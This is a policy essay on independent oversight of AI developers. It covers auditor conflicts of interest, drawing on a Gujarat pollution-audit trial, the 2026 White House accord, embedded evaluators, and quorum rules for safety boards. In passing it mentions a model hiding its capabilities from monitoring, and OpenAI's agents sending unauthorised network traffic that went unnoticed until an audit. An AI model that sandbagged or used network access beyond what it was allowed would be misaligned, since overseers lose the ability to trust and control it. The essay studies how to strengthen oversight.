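Most developers have published little about independent oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

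The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20 per cent, but a company that copied its best rival on each point could have reached 75 per cent. The policies often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. They also used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as a pause in development. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues concluded that independent oversight was largely absent.

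The scores measure what companies wrote in their policies, so a company could have a good overseer that its policy does not mention. They also involve some subjective judgement, and a young industry may be bound to do badly against standards that airlines and nuclear operators took decades to develop. The industry's youth is a weaker excuse in governance than in any other area, because a company can copy an audit committee or a risk officer from another industry without solving a new technical problem, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero even for internal audit.

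## Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and the audits of AI developers

An outside auditor could check some of what AI developers do not check themselves. Unlike a board, a single auditor needs no quorum, so no bloc can stop its work by staying away. But the company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire somebody else the next year. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to report good news.

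Arguments about this conflict of interest often start with a scandal. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites Enron, the American company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms collapsed. A scandal shows that auditors can fail, but not whether paying them differently would have helped. The best evidence on that comes from a two-year randomised trial at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

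### How Gujarat's audits worked before the trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

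The system had several safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

These rules did not keep auditors honest. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that stayed in the old system during the trial reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently saving money by skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not act on them.

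### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By random draw, 233 of them entered a new audit system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
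3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, for the same pollutants in the same places. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks.

To set the pay, the researchers gave each auditor a score for each pollutant *p*:

*d(p)* = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-check readings

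Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant a perfect match, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

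Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

### Less false reporting and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in the air. They reported 73 per cent of plants as just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it. The re-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Auditors were apparently inventing figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

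Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings in the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued. For particles, 39 per cent of auditors' readings in the new system were just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the re-checks.

Nine audit firms worked in both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When each firm's reports under the two systems were compared, auditors were an estimated 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors, since the same firms reported differently under different incentives.

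Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. This result is less certain than the one on reporting. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also account for part of the difference in average pollution, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and her colleagues argue against capping the readings, because those plants had a record of violations.

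The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its power in under 10 per cent of cases where the plant was less than 50 per cent over a limit, but in over 70 per cent of cases where it exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

### Which of the four changes worked?

The trial measured only the combined effect of the four changes. The researchers had too few plants to test each one alone, and they doubted that some would work alone. For example, if plants can still choose their auditor, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when somebody else pays. If nobody checks the results, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings.

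Accuracy pay began only in the second year, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with plants in the old one. But the researchers did not randomise this change, so they had to assume that nothing else altered auditors' reports at the same time. The evidence on re-checks is more tentative. Late in the trial, reports on plants in the old system were more accurate if one of the auditor's clients had recently been re-checked.

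The trial therefore does not show that a pooled fund alone would make auditors honest. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges doing the re-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

Applying the package to AI would be harder. A second laboratory can measure the pollutant concentration in a water sample, but an AI auditor may have to judge whether a company's monitoring would detect a model that was hiding its capabilities. A second team can rerun some of the tests, but if its results differ, the first team may have been dishonest or may just have used a different method. Paying auditors to agree with the second team could reward conventional answers.

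The market for AI audits is also much smaller. A Gujarat team with 15 clients lost a fifteenth of its audits if one plant left, while a firm that audits two AI developers could lose half of its AI business if one left. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in a concentrated market may care more about their reputation for quality, but they add that American experience shows concern for reputation is not enough without a regulator.

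### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the terms as "police yourselves".

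According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is one page long and has four layers of controls and audits. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, and brings in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board-level safety committees.

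The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the terms at length. The quoted terms do not specify who selects, pays or dismisses the auditor, so each company presumably does all three. They have auditors report to the board committee and do not require anyone to publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

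The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If a developer decides to review one in every thousand of its AI agents' actions, an auditor could confirm that it does so without asking whether that is enough. The companies are to meet and agree on standards among themselves, so they will also influence what auditors measure them against.

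The companies and officials met again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
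| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet |

A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before the committee that will receive the auditor's reports has to meet. Managers could choose by themselves who will check their work. It would be easy to have the committee meet first. In US listed companies, a committee of independent directors has to appoint the financial auditor, and an AI developer could give its new committee the same job.

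The deadlines at least make the promise easier to check, because by January outsiders can ask each company for its auditor's name. The December statement also describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which sounds broader than the accord's wording. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, around the start of February 2027, and could recommend rules for auditors.

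Some auditors want such rules. In November, Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance services, asked in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Established firms would benefit from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, so readers should allow for that interest. But undercutting is a real problem. In Gujarat, plants paid less for an audit report than it cost to take the measurements.

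### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In the same month as the accord, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step.

This would address a problem the accord leaves open. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that when AI developers let outsiders see private information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Evaluators who are permanently on site can follow a problem as it develops without needing a new invitation each time.

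OpenAI's trouble with its own agents in 2026 shows why that could matter. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, its engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised network traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. A resident evaluator might have asked about the traffic in May. But the engineers had full access too and still missed what it meant, so access alone doesn't guarantee that an evaluator would have understood it.

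Amodei gave bank supervision as his model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three things missing from his plan: the bank doesn't pay its supervisor directly, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning and then to an order, and it can ultimately act, for instance by freezing a product. When they wrote in October, they knew of no AI laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

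Their criticism is fair, but it understates the value of an evaluator who can look around freely. An outside body with the power to halt a release would not know when to use it unless somebody told it what was happening inside the company. The weaker part of the pledge is the word "permanent". If Anthropic or OpenAI chooses the evaluators and can end their contracts, access lasts only as long as the company wants. Evaluators who sit beside the same colleagues for years may also become less impartial, so there is reason to rotate them as Gujarat rotated its audit firms.

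### Legislation in Illinois and California

State legislators have also considered outside checks, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, with certification voluntary for developers.

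Enrolment can help a state exclude auditors it catches cheating. But Gujarat's auditors also needed state certificates, and many still filed false reports because the plants chose and paid them. Enrolment does little to prevent this unless the state also checks a sample of the auditors' work.

The approach in SB 813 resembles the "regulatory markets" that a United Nations scientific panel on AI lists among its options. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, companies in such a market buy oversight from private supervisors that the government licenses and oversees. Developers may look for the most lenient supervisor, so the government has to be willing to withdraw a licence, even from one that every developer likes.

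The same concern applies to SB 315 or any other law that brings in outside auditors. A legal duty to have an audit is stronger than a voluntary accord because a company cannot drop it. But audits were compulsory in Gujarat too, so a law also needs to settle who picks the auditor, where the fee comes from and who can end the appointment.

### Rules for the auditors' own interests

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would observe a cooling-off period. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would enforce standards and could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of US public companies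 since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

Each rule covers a different kind of dependence. An engineer might leave an AI developer in January, join an audit firm and keep her shares in the developer. A one-year cooling-off period would stop her from auditing her old employer until the next January, but she would have a stake in the result for as long as she held the shares. A disclosure rule would let others see the stake without removing it. To avoid the conflict, she would have to sell the shares or stay off that audit.

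Now suppose the auditor has no shares in the developer but hopes it will rehire her. She has nothing to disclose yet, so disclosure doesn't help. A cooling-off period after the audit helps because it prevents the developer from offering her a job straight away in return for a favorable report.

None of these rules changes who pays the audit firm. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and call for urgent work on other ways of paying. They also grade audits on four levels, by how much confidence an outsider can place in them. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth. Until somebody does, even a financially independent auditor will depend on the company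 for information.

The paper has more than 40 authors. Several work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits, but they are proposing restrictions on themselves.

### A fund that every developer pays into

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating developers contribute to a pooled fund, which an independent body would use to pay the people who scrutinise them. These people would work inside each company with an employee's access and could halt a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive, so the company could not dismiss them.

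The independent body would have five to seven members, and no developer or investment fund under its review would have a seat. It would judge whether companies had given adequate public answers about who can say no to a risky decision. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. A levy on developers and large investors would pay for the body, and no contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of the money. The body would need two years of funding in hand before publishing its first judgement.

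The 20 per cent cap works rather like a quorum for the levy, because at least five contributors are needed to cover the full cost without any of them exceeding it. If the six signatories of the White House accord were the only contributors and paid equal shares, each would provide about 17 per cent. If one left, the other five could still meet the cap by paying exactly 20 per cent each, but two developers that disliked the body could make the cap impossible to meet by leaving together. Contributions from investors would reduce this risk, so it would be sensible to sign them up before the body started work.

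A pool would depend less on any one company than Meta's Oversight Board depends on Meta. If one of six equal contributors stopped paying, the auditors would lose a sixth of their money and could still examine the others, though they might lose access to the company that left. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. They suggest that insurers, customers and providers of computing power make supervision a condition of doing business, and they expect lasting oversight to require a law.

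Independent pay would not make supervisors willing to use their powers, either. The Swiss banking supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if companies adopt their ideas.

The table compares these arrangements with Gujarat's. The entries for the accord and the pledges are partly inferred from what they leave unsaid.

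| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who can end the appointment? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Not the plant | The plant and the regulator |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | A committee of the company's board |
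| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the company | No outside fund announced | Presumably the company | Unclear |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal | Apparently the independent body | A pooled fund | Not the company | The supervisor, with a summary for the public |

The accord most resembles Gujarat's old system, but it is weaker in one respect, because the findings go to the company's own directors and no regulator has to see them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An honest report to an AI developer's board might lead to a similar improvement, but only if the directors were willing to delay a product.

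### Too few independent experts?

A practical objection to all these rules is that few people understand the most advanced AI systems well enough to audit them, and most of them have ties to the companies that build the systems. Brundage himself used to work at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that people who can do the work "have often worked for a laboratory, or will". If the rules exclude everyone with such ties, the remaining auditors may be independent but easy to fool.

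Suppose 100 people can properly test a model for dangerous behaviour, and 70 of them have worked for an AI developer in the past two years. If people were barred from auditing any developer for two years after working for one, 30 would be left. If they were barred only from auditing their own former employer, and 25 of the 70 had worked for the developer being audited, 75 could still take part. The narrower rule keeps far more expertise, but a former employee of a rival may hold shares in that rival and gain from a harsh report. The rule should therefore also bar auditors from holding shares in any developer, at least while they are auditing one.

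The result from Gujarat also weakens the objection. Audit firms that had worked under a corrupt system for years became much more truthful under the new one, so their ties to the industry did not make honest work impossible. However, the trial mainly changed financial ties. It did not test what happens when auditors share their clients' beliefs about the technology, or have friends whose careers depend on the next release.

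Some audit work does not need rare expertise. An ordinary auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, who overruled a warning, and whether the board committee saw the results. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover governance records and staff interviews as well as models, and suggest that firms form consortia when none has all the skills. A team could then have former developers design the technical tests and put people without such ties in charge of the conclusions.

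The objection is strongest for re-checks. In Gujarat, engineering colleges could check the auditors because they had the same equipment and never audited those plants themselves. Re-checking AI audits in the same way would require a second group of experts who do not compete for the audits. Universities and government institutes are the obvious candidates, if they can pay enough to keep their staff. In the trial, the pool paid nearly twice what plants were paying for an audit. AI auditors may need a similar increase, since developers are competing to hire the same people.

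### Replacing the auditor or shutting it out

A company that wants to avoid scrutiny from a board may need several members to stay away, but with an auditor it has to deal with only one firm. It can decline to renew the contract, and a new auditor will need months to learn how the company works. It can also keep the auditor and withhold what the auditor needs.

Suppose that on 1 March an auditor asks for the records of a worrying test. The company releases the model on 15 March, and its lawyers send the records on 20 March, after a careful review. Nobody refused the request, but the records arrived too late for the auditor to influence the release. The accord's published terms do not require a developer to wait for the auditor before launching a model, so delay benefits the company.

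On paper, Gujarat had the opposite default, because a plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30 per cent of the plants in the trial filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others apparently decided to take the risk. A default that favours the auditor therefore works only if somebody enforces it.

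Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A contract could make the auditor's continued access one of those assumptions. If the company then shut the auditor out, the findings of its last favourable report would lapse, and customers or insurers who relied on that report would have a reason to ask why.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want supervisors to record and publish every limit on their access. Journalists can see a boycott of a parliamentary committee from the empty chairs, but they cannot tell how long an auditor has waited for a document unless somebody publishes the dates of the request and the reply.

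## Rules that keep a board able to act, compared across the cases

A rule that lets a board act when members are absent may not help when members are dismissed or resign, or when the chair calls no meetings. The table compares the cases.

| Body | Who appoints members | Who pays | Quorum | Who convenes | How work stopped | What restarted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana's Public Accounts Committee | Government side fills five seats, opposition four | Public funds | Chair plus two from each side | Chair | Government members stayed away; later two opposition members walked out | The absent members came back |
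| Ghana's Public Accounts Committee | Parties in parliament | Public funds | Accounts differ on which rule applied | Chair | Majority members left a hearing | New dates in the parliamentary recess |
| Sri Lanka's Committee on Public Enterprises | Parties in parliament | Public funds | Four | Unclear | It carried on after opposition members resigned | Not needed |
| Guyana Elections Commission | Political sides nominate members | Public funds | Unclear | Chair | Chair called no meetings | Nothing by November 2026 |
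| PCLOB | President, with Senate approval | Federal budget | Three of five seats | Chair or a majority of members | President dismissed three members | No sign of a new quorum; staff kept reporting |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees, after a vote by the board | Meta, through a trust | Majority of members; all five on a panel | Lead co-chair or a majority of members | It carried on, but Meta cut its money | Meta paid a top-up |
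| Google's advisory council | Google | Unclear | Unclear | Google | Google closed it after nine days | Nothing |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon, then the board itself | Axon | Unclear | Chair called the last emergency meeting | Nine of twelve members resigned | Axon set up a different council |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Nonprofit's board | Company supplies staff and resources | Unpublished; three of four by default | Unclear | No known stoppage | Not needed |
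| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No known stoppage, but two of five seats stood empty in May 2024 | New trustees |

As far as public accounts show, none of these bodies had a rule requiring anyone to get it working again. Work resumed when the people who had stayed away returned, or when those who controlled the seats or the money chose to act. The US labour board, for example, waited almost a year for new appointments.

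### A nine-seat board under four quorum rules

Suppose an AI developer sets up a nine-seat safety board. The company appoints four members, outside bodies appoint four, and the ninth is the chair. The number of absences needed to stop a meeting is again the number of available members, minus the quorum, plus one.

| Quorum | Absentees who can stop a meeting | Fewest votes that can carry a motion | Can one side's four members meet alone? |
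|---|---|---|---|
| Any three | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| Any five | 5 | 3 | No |
| Two from each side plus the chair | 3 from one side, or the chair alone | 3 | No |
| Any five, with three members recused and not counted | 2 | 3 | No |

A quorum of three makes it very hard to block a meeting by boycott, because if one whole side stays away, the other side and the chair can still meet. But at a meeting of three, two people can decide for a board of nine. The company's four appointees could also wait for a week when everyone else is travelling and hold a lawful meeting by themselves.

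With a quorum of five, neither side can meet without the chair or somebody from the other side, which is a useful protection. The board can still meet if one side boycotts it, but only if everybody else attends, so one member's illness would be enough to prevent a meeting.

The two-sided rule ensures that both sides are present, but it lets three people on either side stop a meeting by staying away (4 − 2 + 1). It also requires the chair to attend unless a deputy can count in the chair's place.

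Recusal makes the five-member quorum much easier to block. If three members withdraw because of conflicts of interest, six remain, and any two of them can stop the meeting by staying away (6 − 5 + 1). If the board instead counted recused members towards the quorum, five of the other six would have to stay away to stop a meeting. But a meeting could then consist of three members who may not vote and two who may, so two people would again decide for everybody.

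### If the release needs the board's approval

To compare the rules, suppose the four company appointees want to release a model, and the four outside members and the chair do not. At a full meeting, the release would lose five to four. A motion needs a majority of those present, and everyone not boycotting attends. In the recusal case, two company appointees and one outside member withdraw.

Each rule then faces five problems: a boycott by one side, a boycott by the other, a chair who refuses to call the meeting, three empty outside seats, and a company that stops paying for the board. In the fifth, two outside members resign because they cannot afford to serve unpaid.

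The results below assume that the company must hold the model back until the board approves it.

| Problem | Any three | Any five | Two from each side plus chair | Any five, three recused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company side stays away | No release | No release | No release | No release |
| Outside members stay away | Release, 4–1 | Release, 4–1 | No release | No release |
| Chair will not call a meeting | No release | No release | No release | No release |
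| Three outside seats empty | Release, 4–2 | Release, 4–2 | No release | No release |
| Funding cut, two outside members leave | Release, 4–3 | Release, 4–3 | Release, 4–3 | No release |

The company's side gains nothing by staying away, because it needs a vote to approve the release. Under the two-sided rule, the outside members can hold up the release by boycotting the meeting, though in this case they would have won the vote anyway. If the chair had agreed with the company, the release would have had a five-to-four majority, but three outside members could still have blocked it by staying away.

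Under the rule that any five members make a quorum, opponents can sometimes block a vote they are about to lose by leaving. The company has only four appointees, who cannot form a quorum alone. If the outside members boycott a meeting, the chair can decide whether it goes ahead by attending or staying away. If three outside seats are empty, the chair and the remaining outside member can prevent a meeting by both staying away.

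The absolute majority that Vermeule favours deals with this better than a higher quorum. If approval takes five votes however many members attend, the company's four appointees can never approve a release by themselves, so all seven releases in the table disappear. But if the chair votes with them, they have five votes, and the outside members cannot stop the release by staying away. A quorum of three is safe for approvals under this rule, since three people cannot cast five votes.

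The rule makes approval harder when members recuse themselves. Approval would take five of the remaining six votes, so two opponents could block it, and the company would have a reason to discourage recusals. Substitutes for recused members would reduce this problem.

### If the release goes ahead unless the board objects

Now suppose the company can release the model on Monday unless the board votes to object. The members and their views are the same.

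| Problem | Any three | Any five | Two from each side plus chair | Any five, three recused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company side stays away | Board objects, 5–0 | Board objects, 5–0 | Release | Release |
| Outside members stay away | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| Chair will not call a meeting | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| Three outside seats empty | Release | Release | Release | Release |
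| Funding cut, two outside members leave | Release | Release | Release | Release |

The board stops the release in only two of the twenty cases. A low quorum helps against a boycott by the company's side, but not against empty seats, a lack of money or a chair who does not act. Under the two-sided rule, the company could also create the effect of a permanent boycott by leaving three of its own seats empty.

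Changing the default outcome therefore protects this board more than changing its quorum. If the board must approve a release, the company has a reason to fill the seats, pay the staff and press the chair for a date. However, a disorganised board, or one that dislikes the company, can then delay a harmless product. A deadline could limit the delay, but if the model is released automatically once it passes, the company's side can again get its way by staying away.

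Developers who will not accept an approval rule could let a minority impose a short pause. If any three members could delay a release for two weeks, the outside members could do so even with one seat empty. But a two-week delay might be valuable to the company's rivals, so the rule should stop members from imposing repeated pauses for the same reason.

### A lower quorum for hearing evidence

A board can set a lower quorum for questioning a witness than for approving a release. In committees of the US House of Representatives, two members are enough to hear testimony, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). For most committees, a third of the members can take other actions, but a majority must actually be present to send a bill or recommendation to the House.

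Under these rules, 44 members of a 45-member committee would have to stay away to stop a hearing, 31 to stop most other business, and 23 to stop a report. The House Committee on Rules instead requires a quorum of three or five members for testimony, depending on the subject, and a majority for anything else.

With a similar rule, three members of the nine-seat board could hear from the engineers who tested a model, even if approval required five votes. A boycott would then delay the decision, but the remaining members could still learn about the model.

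Two members of the same party can hold a one-sided hearing, so some House committees require or encourage the two to come from different parties. A requirement lets either party block a hearing by staying away, which the low quorum was meant to prevent. A rule that only encourages both parties to attend avoids this problem, but a party can ignore it.

A low hearing quorum is also less useful if witnesses can refuse to come. House committees need a majority present to issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Quorum Requirements in the House* (2015). They also need a majority present to publish evidence taken in private. A majority can therefore still limit what members at a small hearing can find out and publish. A safety board's charter could avoid this by giving any three members the right to see test results and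 question staff. The company would reasonably worry about leaks, so those members might have to keep trade secrets confidential.

### Second meetings and substitutes

Some organisations lower the quorum when a first meeting fails to reach it. In a 1954 case before the Supreme Court of Puerto Rico, a company's by-laws required the secretary to notify absent shareholders of a new date. Any number of shareholders would be a quorum at that second meeting, so absentees could delay the business only once.

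Even a lenient rule needs somebody who can enforce it. At the annual meeting in December 1953, two shareholders pointed out that there was no quorum. Those holding most of the shares in the room overruled them and elected five directors anyway, rather than wait for a new date.

Suppose the nine-seat board needs its two-sided quorum to meet on Thursday, but any three members can meet a week later. If the company's side skips the first meeting, the outside members and the chair can still object at the second. But if the company releases the model on Monday, their objection comes too late. The rule only works if the company has to wait for the second meeting to release the model.

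The smaller quorum can also help the side that caused the delay. Its members could miss the first meeting and then attend the second while their opponents are away. Clear notice and a requirement of five votes for approval both reduce this danger.

The wording of an adjournment rule can undo other protections. In the Singapore High Court's *Lim Yew Ming v Aik Chuan Construction Pte Ltd and others* (2015), under the articles of a family building company, most meetings that lacked a quorum were adjourned to the following week, but a meeting that shareholders had formally demanded was dissolved after half an hour without a quorum. Boycotters could therefore end the meetings that other shareholders had demanded.

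A board can keep the higher quorum by using substitutes. If alternates replace the three recused members of the nine-seat board, nine people can sit, and five must stay away to stop a meeting, instead of two. Ghana's privileges committee and Meta's panels already replace members with conflicts. A New York law for acute emergencies, published by the New York State Senate, goes further by letting an institution's emergency board elect acting directors to replace absent ones temporarily.

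If the company can choose a new substitute for each dispute, it can pick someone who already agrees with it. A standing list of substitutes, which each side draws up at the start of the year, would make this harder. The substitutes would need to read the same papers as the members, so a nine-seat board might have to pay and brief twelve or thirteen people.

### Letting members call the meeting

A quorum rule is irrelevant if the chair never calls a meeting. The House has a procedure for this, which the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report sets out:

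1. Three or more members file a written request for a special meeting on a particular subject.
2. The chair has three calendar days to schedule the meeting, which must take place within seven days of the request.
3. If the chair does not act, a majority of the committee can file a notice that sets the date and hour.
4. The committee meets and can consider only that subject.

House rules also prevent the chair from blocking a meeting by staying away. If the chair is absent, the vice chair presides, and if both are absent, the highest-ranking majority-party member present does.

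This would have given Guyana's elections commissioners a way around their chair, if a majority of them wanted to meet. It would not always help the nine-seat board. Three outside members could make the request, but if the chair refused, five members would have to sign the notice, and only four are outside members. The chair and the company's side could still act together to prevent a meeting. Under the two-sided quorum, the chair could also agree to a date and then not attend.

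Company law gives a smaller minority more power. In Bermuda, shareholders with a tenth of the voting capital can demand a general meeting. If the directors do not start to convene it within 21 days, those who hold more than half the votes behind the demand can convene it themselves within three months of the demand. The company repays their reasonable expenses and deducts them from the fees of the directors who failed to act. The Supreme Court of Bermuda's *John Singleton v Ace Brewing Co. Ltd* (2026) sets out these rules.

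John Singleton held about 17 per cent of the brewing company's shares, and its two directors held the rest. They held a meeting he demanded in 2024, but he complained that they had removed a substantial part of the business he proposed. When they refused his next demand in 2025, he asked the court for an independent chair and secretary and a quorum of one shareholder. His complaint gives only one side of the dispute, but it shows why the House procedure fixes a meeting's subject as well as its date. Otherwise, whoever calls the meeting can fill the agenda with other business.

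Twenty-one days is too long for a safety board, because a company could finish a launch in that time. The charter could instead let any two members call a meeting at 48 hours' notice. Two members might abuse this right, so the charter could also limit how often they may call meetings on the same subject.

### A minority's right to open an inquiry

Being able to meet does not help members whom the majority always outvotes. Article 44 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, addresses this by requiring the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one, even if the majority thinks the subject doesn't deserve an inquiry. The Bundestag lists this right among its important minority rights.

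A fixed share can fail when the minority becomes too small. After the 2013 election, the governing coalition held more than two-thirds of the Bundestag's seats, and the two opposition groups together held less than a quarter. In January 2014 the Greens and the Left argued in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Sicherung der Oppositionsrechte in der 18. Wahlperiode* (2014) that many of parliament's powers of control could lose their effect. Their accompanying proposal, Bundestag (2014), would have given some rights to the two opposition groups acting together.

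The Bundestag instead adopted a rule that let 120 members demand an inquiry. This was generous of the coalition, but the right was less secure than the one in the constitution. In a later ruling (GUARDINT provides an English text), the Federal Constitutional Court treated the new rule as an internal rule of procedure. The rule therefore could not create minority rights, enforceable under constitutional law, that went beyond Article 44. The opposition could use the lower threshold but could not rely on the court to protect it.

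Thresholds can also rise. The German state of Rhineland-Palatinate has amended its constitution to require a quarter of members, instead of a fifth, to open an inquiry, according to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2026), a paper of the state's parliament. On a nine-seat board, the same change would raise the number of members needed from two (a fifth is 1.8) to three (a quarter is 2.25). If two outside members were left after a funding cut, they could open an inquiry under the lower threshold but not the higher one.

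A developer that copies this idea should put the right in the board's charter and not let the company or a bare majority of the board remove it. The inquiry also needs its own low quorum, because otherwise the majority could allow it and then block it by staying away from the hearings.

Inquiries take up the time of the company's engineers, who must answer questions and find documents. Two hostile members could open one inquiry after another. Limiting each side to one open inquiry at a time would limit the burden without letting the majority choose the subject. Unless the charter also delays the release, the company can ship the model while the inquiry is still collecting evidence.

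### Filling seats and protecting the money

To deal with vacancies, which a lower quorum or a right to call meetings does not fill, some company laws let those who appoint directors act without the usual quorum. In New York, shareholders with at least 10 per cent of the stock can require a special meeting to elect directors, and the election can go ahead without a quorum, according to a lawyer quoted in CooperatorNews' *Q&A*. In Delaware, the shares represented at a court-ordered annual meeting count as a quorum, however few, according to a case on FindLaw.

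These rules make it hard for a large shareholder to keep a board empty by staying away from elections. They would not help the nine-seat board if the appointing body did nothing. The board's charter could let the remaining outside members fill an outside seat after 30 days, and provide for a court or another independent body to fill it if no outside members remained. Members might choose colleagues who are too close to them, but this risk is smaller if the appointments are temporary.

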